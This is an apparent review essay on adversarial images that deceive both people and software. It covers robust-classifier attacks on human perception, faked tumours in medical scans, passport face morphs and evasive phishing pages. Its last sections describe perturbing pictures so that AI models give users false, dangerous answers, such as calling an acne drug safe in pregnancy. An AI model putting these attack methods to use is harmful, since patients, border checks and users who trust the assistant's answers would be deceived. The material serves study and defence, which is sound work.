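An ordinary classifier can rely on patterns that people can't see. Suppose a network has to tell dogs from cats, and the muzzle has a value of +0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats but is hidden in a tenth of the pictures. Each picture also has 10,000 faint features, which average +0.01 for dogs and −0.01 for cats and vary randomly by about 0.5. One faint feature is nearly useless alone, but the average of all 10,000 varies by only about 0.005, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. An ordinary network therefore gains accuracy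 by using the faint features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.03 can lower a dog's faint features from an average of 0.01 to −0.02, which is more cat-like than a real cat, but can only lower the muzzle from 0.5 to 0.47. A network trained against this attacker has to ignore the faint features and rely on the muzzle. To change that network's answer, the attacker must redraw the muzzle, and a person can see that change.

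*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) argues that because people ignore small pixel changes, a network trained to ignore them too should use features closer to the ones people use. This fits the paper's pictures, in which large perturbations computed on robust networks often made images look like examples of another class.

Gradients that look meaningful to people also appear in classifiers made robust without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse by training networks directly to have such gradients, and found that the networks became more robust.

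There are several compatible explanations for why the gradients of robust classifiers look meaningful to people. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a proof that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without changing its accuracy, so ordinary training does not push them to resemble anything recognizable. Adversarial training constrains them because the attacks it trains on follow those gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes the effect to robustness against changes that lead away from realistic images. If such changes barely affect the classifier, its gradient must point mostly along directions in which real images differ. The paper also notes that robust gradients resemble the directions a diffusion model follows when it turns noise into a picture.

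For years, the evidence that people see the target class in these images came mostly from researchers looking at their own figures. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that nobody had yet studied this in depth.

### Nine labels and a fifth of a second

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used four versions of the network ResNet-50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They altered photographs using projected gradient descent. Untargeted attacks pushed the network away from the correct class, and targeted attacks pushed it toward each of the eight other classes in turn.

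The 119 online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose among dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect, with no time limit. In the experiment of Elsayed and colleagues, people saw each image for only 63 milliseconds, and a pattern then appeared to interrupt their processing of it. This experiment used no such pattern.

The largest budget in the main results was an L2 norm of 30. Gaziv and colleagues call this "low-norm", which is easy to misread as "invisible". The images have 150,528 values between 0 and 1, so the average change per value (more exactly, the root of the mean squared change) is

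$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \times 255 \approx 19.7$$

intensity levels out of 255.

| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | L2 norm | Average change per value, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Training budget of the most effective robust network | 3 | 2.0 |
| The usual 8/255, used in full everywhere | 12.2 | 8 |
| Largest budget in the main results | 30 | 19.7 |
| Typical distance between two photographs | 130 | 85 |

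The attack can also concentrate its changes in one part of the picture. A norm of 30 is enough to darken a 25-by-25-pixel patch by 0.7, or to change an 87-by-87-pixel area by 0.2. The larger area covers 15% of the picture, which is large enough for an animal's face.

Gaziv and colleagues use "low" to mean that random noise of this size hardly affects recognition. According to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, people made errors on 11.6% of unaltered images and 13.4% of images with random noise of norm 30. They may well have seen the noise, but it rarely stopped them from recognising the animal.

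### What people reported

After untargeted attacks with a norm of 30 on the network trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. Targeted attacks moved about 60% of answers to the class the attacker had chosen, compared with about 11% by chance. Attacks on the ordinary network with the same norm had almost no effect on people's answers.

Images made with a network trained on a larger adversarial budget were not always better at changing people's choices. The network trained with a budget of 3 was more effective than the one trained with 1. The network trained with 10 also produced images that reliably changed people's choices, but the pixel changes had to be slightly larger. Pushing the share of target choices past 10% took a change with a norm of about 9 with the budget-3 network and 11 with the budget-10 network.

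Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second network of the same design, trained separately from a different random start. People still needed a change about twice as large as this network did for the same level of disruption.

The starting photograph mattered little. Targeted attacks reached 51% on images of the same nine classes from other sources and 55% on arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. They reached 70% starting from random noise, although many of the resulting images did not look convincingly like the target. The attack could also combine two classes, such as frog and bird, in one image, and people tended to split their answers between them.

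Blending in a random photograph of the target class had no effect at these budgets. This is unsurprising, since a change of 30 covers only 23% of the typical distance between two photographs, so the original still dominates the blend. The attack on the robust network uses the same budget to change the features that count most toward the new class.

Blending can work when the two images are close to begin with. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) changed human faces toward monkey faces, monkey faces toward human faces, and noise toward human faces. They showed each image to people for 1.5 seconds and recorded from face-selective neurons in two monkeys. Blending toward the target class worked best for turning monkey faces or noise into human faces. Turning human faces into monkey faces was hardest. The best methods for that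 were a generative network that translates between the two kinds of face and an attack on a model of the monkeys' neurons. Even the better of these made the neurons respond as they would to a monkey face for only 21% of the images.

The largest change in these experiments averaged about 28 levels per value, which Yuan, Xiao and colleagues call easily perceivable. They call 14 levels barely perceptible, so the 19.7 levels in the later study fall in between, although visibility also depends on the pattern of the change. At 28 levels, a blend was about halfway to the nearest of 250 monkey faces. An attack on 14 ordinary networks at once was essentially ineffective on both people and neurons, even at 28 levels. One robust network was thus a better stand-in for human vision than 14 ordinary ones, though the two studies used different tasks and images.

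### A changed answer or a changed picture

The 60% targeted result is much better evidence than the 90% untargeted result that people saw something the attacker chose. Participants had to pick one of nine animals and could not answer "cannot tell". If an untargeted attack turned a dog into an unrecognisable tangle, a random guess would match the original class only one time in nine, and the other guesses would count as successful disruption. The 90% could therefore include many guesses from people who could not recognise the animal. Such guessing cannot explain why 60% of answers in the targeted test agree on one class out of nine.

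The forced choice still makes the images seem somewhat more deceptive than they were. The attacks that began with noise had the highest rate, 70%, because nothing in the image suggested a category other than the target. A participant who sees fish-like scales in coloured static will reasonably answer "fish" without believing the image is a photograph of one. Gaziv and colleagues did not ask whether the pictures looked genuine, so the experiment measures wrong category judgements but not whether people noticed the manipulation.

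Small samples and inattention are lesser concerns. Some images had answers from only two people, which makes the result for any single image unreliable but matters less for averages. Gaziv and colleagues also corrected the scores for lapses of attention, which they measured with pictures of plain circles and triangles. If a participant answers at random on a share $\gamma$ of trials, a raw score $\hat p$ becomes

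$$p = \frac{\hat p - \gamma/9}{1-\gamma}.$$

At the average lapse rate of 4.9%, this raises a raw score of 57.6% to 60%.

In a follow-up with a norm of 20, disruption was about the same at 800 milliseconds as at 200, so more time did not protect people. This makes the finding stronger but harder to interpret. If unhurried viewers also see a crab, "crab" may be a fair description of the picture, though it is still a mistake if the photograph is supposed to document a real dog.

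The distinction may not matter to an attacker. The network used to compute the image is more sensitive than people, so at a norm of 30 its classification has very probably changed on nearly every image. The joint success rate for that network and a human viewer should therefore be close to the human rate of 60%. Gaziv and colleagues did not report this figure, and an attacker who faces an unknown classifier could not rely on achieving that rate.

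### Changing neurons without changing what people see

The same laboratory later used robust networks to target individual sites in the brain. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) studied the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, in three macaques. On the first day, they recorded the responses of about ten neural sites to thousands of photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those responses and used it to compute changes to new photographs that should raise activity in a chosen site or pattern of sites without changing activity at the others. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the altered photographs.

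The average shift in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations, or roughly two thirds of a site's usual range. This was about 2.6 times as large as the unintended shift. The network consistently predicted a bigger effect than the researchers measured.

The altered photographs looked nearly unchanged to the researchers. The experiment did not test what the monkeys or any person saw, so it provides no direct evidence about categories. But it does give a reason not to infer deception from brain activity. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues suggest that many different states of this brain area may correspond to much the same percept.

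### Digits that divide people

An attacker can also aim for the border between two categories, where people disagree. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated handwritten digits that networks found ambiguous and tested whether people did too. They guided a diffusion model in two ways. In one, a single network had to give equal probabilities to two digits, such as 3 and 7. In the other, one network had to answer "3" and another "7", by minimising

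$$H\big(p_1(y \mid x),\, q_1(y)\big) + H\big(p_2(y \mid x),\, q_2(y)\big).$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' predictions for the image $x$, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the answers the researchers want from them. The cross-entropy $H$ is small when a prediction matches the desired answer.

The diffusion model was trained on real digits, which kept its images from turning into noise. Wei and colleagues also asked 276 people whether earlier images were digits at all, trained another network to predict their answers, and used it to steer image generation away from scribbles. The method includes a crude model of human judgement, which most of the attacks described so far lack.

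In the main experiment, 246 people named digits in 116,715 trials, covering 19,943 images. Another 154 people failed the attention checks. For close to 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits. This figure includes images that nearly everyone read the same way, for which one of the two networks was right.

Wei and colleagues count an image as a success if it also divides people, with each of the two digits getting at least 10% of answers. This threshold is low because each image had only about six answers, so an image passes if five people say "3" and one says "7". The success rate depended heavily on the pair of digits. It exceeded 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but was below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8.

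Participants also agreed with some networks more often than others. When an image was designed so that two networks would classify it as different digits, participants chose the digit intended for CORNet or VGG, both convolutional networks, nearly 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for a simple logistic regression model. A follow-up, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), applied the approach to facial expressions and again found that people tend to disagree about images that confuse networks.

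The last experiment tried to make two particular people disagree in a planned direction. Wei and colleagues recruited 18 participants in six groups of three and paired everyone within each group, which gave 18 pairs. It had four steps:

1. Each participant labelled 500 images.
2. The researchers fine-tuned a separate network on each person's answers.
3. For each pair, they generated about 180 new images, guiding one person's network toward one digit and the other person's toward another.
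4. Both people then labelled these images.

An image counted as a success if the two people chose the two intended digits, one each. The success rate was about 3 percentage points higher than for the first-round images, or about five more images out of 180. Among the successes, the share in which each person chose the digit intended for them rose more, by about 12 points. If this share was 50% for images that were not made for the pair, it would have risen to roughly 62%.

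Both gains were statistically significant, but they show only modest control over what people report. The method made people disagree slightly more often and was somewhat better at predicting which person would give which answer. It also needed 500 answers from each target, which a security guard or a buyer is unlikely to provide. The people who disagreed were not necessarily wrong, because a generated numeral halfway between 4 and 9 has no true label.

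### Robust classifiers that disagree with each other

Controversial stimuli are images that two models confidently classify differently, and they are a severe test of whether a model categorises as people do. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used such images, based on handwritten digits and tiny photographs. When an ordinary network disagreed with a robust one, people tended to agree with the robust one, which fits the results of Gaziv and colleagues. When two robust networks disagreed, the images were often unrecognisable, so people's answers revealed little about where they draw the line between categories.

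Reznik and colleagues got recognisable objects by searching BigGAN's latent space instead of individual pixels. For a pair of robust classifiers $f_\theta$ and $f_\phi$ with target classes $A$ and $B$, they minimised

$$-\log f_\theta(A \mid x) - \log f_\phi(B \mid x),$$

which is low only if both classifiers are confident in their different answers. An evolutionary algorithm proposed 22 candidate images at a time and moved toward the better ones, so the search needed no gradients. The eight classes were four kinds of animal, including a frog and a lion, and four kinds of vehicle, including a race car and a container ship. Ten people judged each of the 1,008 final images.

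The four classifiers matched people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the other participants' majority choice matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The design forced the average of the four classifiers' scores to be close to 50%, but it did not fix the individual scores. If one classifier had judged like people, it would have scored about 86% on its images, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. A simulation by Reznik and colleagues confirmed that a human-like classifier could have scored this high.

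Where all ten people agreed on a picture, the four classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When participants said they were certain, the classifiers matched them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, so ambiguous pictures do not explain the mismatch.

The classifiers did better on images made to divide other models, with agreement of 64.6% to 72.0%. That is similar to the 67.3% average of the 17 robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. Among these 17, neither accuracy on ordinary photographs nor robustness was significantly related to agreement. The sample is small for detecting such a relationship, but it does not support the hope that classifiers with better scores on robustness leaderboards categorize images more like people do.

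### How one network can move people and still disagree with them

These results look contradictory only if moving people's answers requires the same category boundaries as theirs. A simplified picture shows why it doesn't. Let the line between "dog" and "crab" be a flat boundary for the network and another flat boundary for people, both at the same distance $d$ from a photograph of a dog. The attack moves straight toward the network's boundary. If the shortest routes to the two boundaries differ by an angle $\alpha$, the attack crosses the human boundary after a distance of

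$$\frac{d}{\cos \alpha}.$$

People needed about twice the change that a network did, which corresponds to an angle of 60°. In a space with 150,528 dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so 60° indicates a strong relationship. A large enough change moves both the network's and the person's answer from "dog" to "crab". But there are still large regions between the boundaries where the network and people disagree, and a search can find them. Real boundaries are curved and differ in distance, so the 60° is only an illustration.

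The two searches also exploit different features. Gaziv and colleagues pushed an image toward one class, such as crab, on one network, so any feature that both people and robust networks recognise as crab-like helped. Reznik and colleagues needed one robust classifier to classify the image as "lion" and another to classify it as "golden retriever". An obvious mane would push both toward "lion", so the search has to rely on features the two classifiers treat differently. Many of the features that robust classifiers share with one another, and probably with people, therefore cancel out. The better scores on images made for other models support this, since the peculiarities of the two attacked classifiers should affect other models less.

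Adversarial training covers only small distances from the training images, and BigGAN's images can lie far outside them, so a classifier can still have many such peculiarities. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a broader explanation, in which the images that a network accepts as examples of a concept vary in far more dimensions than the images that people would accept. A search can move along any of the extra dimensions until people would no longer put the image in that category, while the network still gives it the same label.

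Part of the difference may come from the kind of robustness training. The 2026 study used classifiers trained against L-infinity changes of 4/255, whereas Gaziv and colleagues mainly used networks trained against L2 changes. They found that targeted attacks on L-infinity-trained networks shifted people's answers significantly less. Nobody has yet run the disagreement test on the L2-trained networks whose attacks shifted answers most, so it is unclear how much closer those networks' categories are to human ones.

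For an attacker, a robust classifier is thus a much better substitute for a person than an ordinary classifier is, but its confidence poorly predicts what people will answer. In the most controversial images for each pairing, the classifiers gave their own label an average probability of 99% when only the two labels were considered, but people chose each classifier's label only about half the time.

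## Medical scans, identity photographs and web pages checked by people and software

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged animals, digits or household objects, and a wrong answer had no consequences. In hospitals, at borders and on the web, people and software often check the same item, and an attacker may have to get past both. In these settings, a fact outside the picture also determines which answer is correct.

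The studies of these settings asked people different questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Setting | What the attacker changes | What researchers measured in people | Did people and software judge the same items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Inserts or removes cancerous tissue | Whether radiologists called the image fake | Only in part, and they answered different questions |
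| CT scans of lungs | Inserts or removes tumours | The diagnosis and, in a later trial, whether radiologists spotted the tampering | Yes |
| Passport photographs | Blends two faces into one | Whether viewers accepted the photograph as a match | No, the morphs were different |
| Phishing pages | Alters text, pictures or the logo | Whether people recognised the page as phishing | Usually the same pages, but not always the same version or the same information |
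| Pictures shown to an AI assistant | Adds noise | Nothing | The assistant and its user would see the same picture, but no users took part |

### Mammograms judged as real or fake

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women screened at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. Biopsies had confirmed breast cancer in 366 of the women. The other 918 had no cancer at screening or for at least a year afterwards. The researchers trained a diagnosis model to tell the two groups apart, and generative networks to add cancerous-looking tissue to healthy images and remove it from images with cancer.

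The diagnosis model labelled 363 of 438 unaltered test images correctly. After the networks altered those 363 images, the model changed its answer on 251 of them (69.1%). Removing cancer worked on 42 of 44 images (95.5%), and inserting it worked on 209 of 319 (65.5%). Removal may have worked more often partly because the model already tended to answer "no cancer". It gave that answer for 349 of the 438 unaltered images, including 30 of the 74 that showed cancer.

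The model also distinguished images with cancer from those without it better when the images were altered than when they were real. Given one random real image of each kind, it gave the image with cancer a higher cancer score 82% of the time. For altered images, sorted by what they were meant to look like, the figure was 94%. The generative networks may have drawn unusually typical signs of cancer, although the effect disappeared at a lower resolution, where the figure was 79%.

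Five breast-imaging radiologists then looked at images over five sessions:

1. They viewed 100 real mammograms, knowing that all were real, to get used to the reduced resolution.
2. They judged another 100 real images without knowing whether any were fake.
3. They judged 436 images, half of them altered.
4. They studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, each with a third picture that showed the difference.
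5. They judged 440 new images, half of them altered.

They judged each image "real", "not real" or "unsure". Nobody asked them whether the woman had cancer, so the study measured whether the manipulation went unnoticed. It does not show how often a radiologist would have made the wrong diagnosis.

The table shows results before and after the training in the fourth session. "Doubted" means the radiologist called a real image fake or was unsure.

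| Radiologist's experience | Altered images identified, before | After | Real images doubted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 35% | 51% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 0% | 3% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 6% | 5% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 39% | 35% |

The second pair of columns is needed to interpret the first. After training, the radiologist with 13 years of experience identified 14 percentage points more of the altered images but also doubted 16 points more of the real ones, which suggests that this radiologist became more suspicious rather than better at telling them apart. The least experienced radiologist doubted real images more often than altered ones after training. Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly improved. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training helped four of the five with little or no drawback,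 but average accuracy over real and altered images together was 64% both before and after.

Suspicion led to mistakes even in the second session, where every image was real. Three of the five radiologists failed to recognise 40% to 47% of the images as real. Taking more time did not help much, and the two who spent longest on the mixed sessions were the least accurate.

The model's 69.1% and the radiologists' misses cannot be combined into a joint success rate, because the model's figure comes from the test images alone, while the radiologists also saw images from a separate validation set. Missing a fake also differs from missing a cancer, since a radiologist might take an altered image for real and still judge the inserted patch harmless. In a clinic, the radiologist would also have earlier scans and the patient's history, which could expose a sudden change.

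### CT scans that radiologists did diagnose

Two years earlier, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, had asked radiologists for actual diagnoses. Their generative networks altered a small block of a three-dimensional lung scan to add or remove a tumour. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. Screening software that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 diagnosed the same scans.

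| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted cancer, diagnosed as cancer (of 30 scans) | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Removed cancer, diagnosed as healthy (of 30 scans) | 28 | 27 | 26 | 26 |
| Unaltered scans diagnosed correctly (of 20) | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The radiologists and the software judged the same scans, so these counts can be combined into a joint success rate. The software was wrong about all 30 inserted cancers, so every scan that deceived a radiologist also deceived the software. That was 29 or 30 of the 30 scans, depending on the radiologist. For removed cancers, the counts do not show which scans were misjudged, so they give only limits. At least 22 to 24 of the 30 scans, depending on the radiologist, deceived both the radiologist and the software, and at most 26 did. Mirsky and colleagues write that the software was fooled completely,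 but by their counts it still found cancer in 4 of these 30 scans.

When the researchers asked afterwards, the radiologists reported nothing unusual except some noise that one of them had noticed near one removed tumour. They considered nearly all the inserted cancers a risk to the patient if left untreated. They agreed that about a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and the rest needed follow-up.

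The joint rate was high because the edits were realistic. The networks had learned from real lung scans what tumours and healthy tissue look like, and both competent experts and competent software should see a tumour in a scan that has a convincing one drawn into it. The diagnosis is wrong only because the patient does not have the tumour that the scan shows. This is the strongest evidence so far that one edit can deceive experts and software together, but the researchers did not need the methods that attackers use to find blind spots in a classifier.

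In another trial, the researchers told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 new scans, half of them altered. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with inserted cancers and 87% of those with removed ones, according to the paper's introduction. The results section gives 70% and 90%, apparently because it includes the software's results in the average. Each of the radiologists' figures is based on only 15 judgements, from three people who each read five scans, so one judgement changes it by almost seven percentage points.

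A warning probably helps more against insertions because an inserted tumour gives the radiologist something to inspect, while a removed one leaves one ordinary-looking patch of lung among many. The radiologists recognised only 2 of 30 removals, and they wrongly reported a removal at 5 of 23 places where there had never been a tumour. They also had little confidence in their answers, and a doctor who is unsure may not report a suspicion.

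Three radiologists are a small group, but the researchers argue that adding more would not change the results because the three agreed closely. This is plausible for the inserted tumours, which averaged 14.4 mm across and were hard to miss, but less certain for the removals, where the three differed slightly. The screening software is also nearly a decade old. A newer system might detect traces left by the generative networks, but better accuracy at finding tumours would not by itself protect it, since the altered scans convincingly show tumours or healthy tissue.

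### One passport photograph for two people

A face morph is a photograph that blends the faces of two people. *Face morphing attacks* (2019) describes how morphs can be used for passport fraud. Someone with a clean record applies for a passport with a morph that also resembles a person who is not allowed to travel. The authorities issue a genuine passport, and the other person travels on it.

A face morph has to resemble two people closely enough for either to pass as the person pictured. Unlike a boot redrawn as a sandal, it does not have to cross into another class. Because the morph is not a true picture of either person, whether a match is an error depends on who is entitled to the document.

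In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017) asked 28 people recruited from a university psychology department to act as passport officers. On each trial, the participants saw a photograph of a traveller next to a passport and decided whether the faces matched. They accepted 91% of genuine passport photographs and 8% of photographs of someone else. Although nobody had told them about morphs, they also saw some, and they accepted 68% of those that blended the traveller's face equally with another person's.

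Another 42 people did the same task after seeing examples of morphs and learning what traces to look for, and they could also answer "morph". They accepted the equal blends as genuine only 21% of the time, still well above the 8% for a plain photograph of the wrong person. Some people spotted 14% of the equal blends, while others spotted all of them. Some who matched ordinary faces perfectly were poor at spotting morphs.

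Robertson and colleagues tested the face-unlock software on a Samsung Galaxy S3 phone. Twenty volunteers tried to unlock the phone when the stored photograph was their own, a stranger's, or a morph of the two. The phone unlocked in 27% of attempts with the 50/50 morphs. It never unlocked when the stored photograph was a stranger's, but it failed to unlock 8% of the time when the photograph was the volunteer's own.

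The similarity between the phone's 27% and the warned viewers' 21% is weak evidence that the same morphs would deceive both people and phones. The human participants never saw the volunteers' morphs, which were new, and the phone compared a stored picture with a live face instead of another photograph. Each test also checked the morph against only one of the two people in it. If officials accept a morph for each person 68% of the time, they accept it for both between 36% and 68% of the time, or 46% if the two decisions are independent. At the warned viewers' rate of 21%, both people would get through only about 4% of the time if the decisions were independent.

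None of the participants checked passports for a living. That may matter less than it seems, because *Face morphing attacks* and Robertson and colleagues both cite earlier research in which passport officers matched unfamiliar faces no better than students did. But that research used ordinary photographs, and officers trained to look for morphs may do better with them. Robertson and colleagues made their morphs with a readily available program and did not retouch them, whereas a serious fraudster would remove the ghostly outlines that gave many of them away.

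The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests recognition software on a much larger scale and with a measure better suited to the fraud. NIST's *FATE MORPH* page reports the share of morphs that match both contributors when the software is set to wrongly match one pair of strangers in 10,000. Mei Ngan of NIST presented the latest results in May 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, the most accurate recognition programs are still highly susceptible to morphs. Over seven years, leading developers greatly reduced how often their software fails to recognise the right person, but its vulnerability to morphs fell little, if at all.

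The two trends are probably connected. Software that recognises people despite ageing, bad light or a new haircut has to tolerate differences between two pictures of a face, and a half-blended face may fall within that tolerance. Stricter matching made the old phone safer in one respect, but it also meant the phone sometimes failed to recognise its owner. Ngan suggested that the problem might disappear if developers taught their software to tell twins apart, which would require it to use finer differences between faces.

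In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, guidance for passport agencies and border authorities, Ngan and Grother (2025) explain why the same morphed photograph can fool both people and software. A border guard notices that the traveller resembles the picture, and the software computes a high similarity for the same reason. People readily detect a morph of two celebrities, but a morph of two strangers looks like a third stranger. The most dangerous morphs combine people of the same sex and of similar age and race. Retouching the picture, or printing and rescanning it, can hide the remaining traces.

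Nobody knows how common such photographs are. Ngan and Grother note that the known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration checks, which would miss the successful ones. They recommend that agencies take the photograph themselves where possible. Software that compares a suspect picture with a live one can also help. One leading program now catches about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photograph in 100. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that programs that examine a single picture generally missed more than 88% of morphs at the same rate of false alarms.

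NIST's measure counts how often two travellers' faces both deceive one program, but does not include the border guard's decision. To find how often morphs deceive both officers and software at a border, researchers would have to show the same morphs to both, once for each of the two travellers.

### Web pages that got past a phishing detector

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or other company to steal passwords. It has to evade any automatic detector and then persuade a person, so it is a natural test of joint deception. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed 470 people pages imitating 15 well-known brands. All participants also saw genuine pages. Half were shown ordinary phishing pages, and the rest were shown phishing pages that had evaded a detector.

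The researchers made some of the evasive pages themselves, adding typing errors to the text, extra pictures at the bottom, a password field that showed what the user typed, or a new background. Of these pages, they used only those their own detector had missed. The rest were real phishing pages that a security company's product had missed.

Participants recognised 51% of the ordinary phishing pages, 85% of the pages altered with typing errors, and 50% to 56% of the pages with each of the other three alterations. None of those last three rates differed significantly from the rate for ordinary phishing pages, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference of roughly ten points. All these pages had already fooled the detector, so in about half of the judgements on them both the software and the person failed. That rate would be lower if it included pages that the detector caught.

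People often noticed typing errors but rarely noticed the attacker's other changes. Of the usable explanations participants gave for pages with typing errors, 74% mentioned the errors. The corresponding figures were 13% for added pictures, 8% for the visible password and 4% for the new background. Many participants correctly called a page phishing for an unrelated reason, such as an odd layout or a request they did not expect from that company. Changing the background alters far more pixels than misspelling a word, so these results are further evidence that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether people will notice it.

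Participants recognised the real evasive pages as phishing 63% of the time, more often than ordinary phishing pages. Evasion may not explain the difference, because the evasive pages imitated only 8 of the 15 brands and the criminals who made them may have been careless. In their explanations, participants mentioned misspellings, clumsy layouts and wrong logos.

People who said they visited a brand's website at least sometimes had about 16% lower odds of judging its pages correctly. Yuan, Hao and colleagues suspect that familiarity made them overconfident. One participant who had checked a Wells Fargo account just before the study judged a fake Wells Fargo page to be genuine.

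All participants knew that the study was about phishing, so people who are busy with something else would probably recognise fewer phishing pages. The detector examined the code of the researchers' pages, while participants saw screenshots, so they judged the same alterations on different evidence.

Hao, Diwan and colleagues (2024), in *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me*, studied a case in which people and software both look at the image. They attacked a type of detector that compares the logo on a web page with stored logos of well-known brands. If the logo matches but the web address belongs to someone else, the detector flags the page. The attack, LogoMorph, visibly changes a logo while keeping its general style. For example, the altered Bank of America emblem keeps its red colour and diamond-like outline, but its stripes have different spacing and direction.

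This is a concept-based attack in which the logo can change only as far as people still recognise the brand. For 17 of the 18 main brands, 80% to 100% of the logos designed against one detector also got past another. In a study with 150 people, participants identified 59% of the phishing pages with altered logos, compared with 45% of those with the original logos.

People failed to recognise 41% of the altered phishing pages, compared with 55% of the unaltered ones, a drop of a quarter. Hao and colleagues understate this drop when they call the altered pages slightly more noticeable. They also compare the 59% recognition rate to a coin toss, but a coin toss would label half of all genuine pages as phishing. The participants of Yuan, Hao and colleagues did so only 12% to 14% of the time, so recognising 59% of the fakes is much better than guessing. An attacker may still accept the drop, because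 pages blocked by the detector would not reach people at all.

Other studies of evasive phishing are harder to use as evidence of joint deception. In *I can't recognize (yet)*, by Yuan, Rado and colleagues, 247 participants trusted 70% of the altered pages. But the detectors had judged an incomplete version of each page, while the participants saw the finished one. The attack exploits that difference and does not need a picture that deceives both people and detectors.

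Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed people 18 real phishing pages that had evaded part of a deployed detector. They did not tell participants that the study was about phishing, so the conditions were closer to everyday browsing. But Yuan, Hao and colleagues point out that the study had no ordinary phishing pages for comparison, so it cannot show whether the alterations made people more or less suspicious.

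### When the person believes the software

In all these cases, the person and the software both examine the item, and both may misjudge it. An attacker can also mislead only the software and let its answer mislead the person. In their 2026 study of laundered AI authority, discussed earlier, Zhang and colleagues describe this as exploiting people's trust in an AI assistant. The user sees an ordinary picture, asks about it and receives a confident answer about something else.

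An attack of this kind must make the model give an answer that serves the attacker, while the picture and conversation look normal to whoever reads them. The user does not have to misjudge the picture. A faint perturbation would be useless for persuading a person directly, but it is ideal here because it does not change how the user sees the picture.

One example uses a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The researchers altered it so that public image encoders matched it to a prenatal supplement. They then asked six models whether the drug was safe during pregnancy. Five models answered yes in all five trials. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the drug and gave a warning. A user could have read the correct name on the box, but someone who asks this question probably does not know the drug's risks.

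The attack also changes the marketplace example, in which a seller needs one picture that appeals to both a price estimator and the buyers. Zhang and colleagues showed models a $50 watch next to a $440 one and asked which to buy. Every model tested chose the $440 watch at first, but all switched to the $50 one after the researchers altered its picture to resemble a Rolex in the encoders' latent space. The buyer still sees a plain watch, so the seller has to rely on the assistant's recommendation to persuade them.

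The answer can mislead even when it contains no false statement about the news. In another example, the user sees a headline about the death of a famous billionaire, while the model perceives a photograph of Elon Musk. When the user asks "who is it?", the model answers with his name, and a reader who sees the headline and the answer together will conclude that he has died. The attack fails when the user asks directly who died that day, because the model can check the news and find no such report.

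Long answers can expose the deception. When the researchers altered a picture of worn-out shoes, the model recommended them but called them Air Jordans, which an attentive user could see was wrong. Text in the picture also makes the attack harder, since the models read it well. The drug photographs needed a noise limit of 32/255, four times the usual one, and noise that strong may be visible. Checking the picture with another tool does not always help. When the researchers altered a picture of Donald Trump to match Musk, Google's image search also returned results about Musk.

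The experiments measured what the models answered. No users took part, so they do not show how many people would have believed the answers, bought the watch or taken the drug. The share of users deceived is the product of two rates:

$$P(\text{user deceived}) = P(\text{model wrong}) \times P(\text{user believes the answer} \mid \text{model wrong}).$$

At GPT-5.4's error rate of 67.5% on the historical photographs, the attack would deceive about 7% of users if one in ten believed the wrong answer, and about 61% if nine in ten did. How many believe it probably depends on the question. Most people already have a view on whether the moon landing happened and may decide that the assistant is wrong. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar medicine has much less reason to doubt the answer.

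## Defences when software and people can make the same mistake

If an AI assistant misreads a picture that its user sees correctly, an attentive user can catch the mistake. Human review helps less when an attacker has added a fake tumour to a CT scan, because the radiologist and the screening software both see the tumour.

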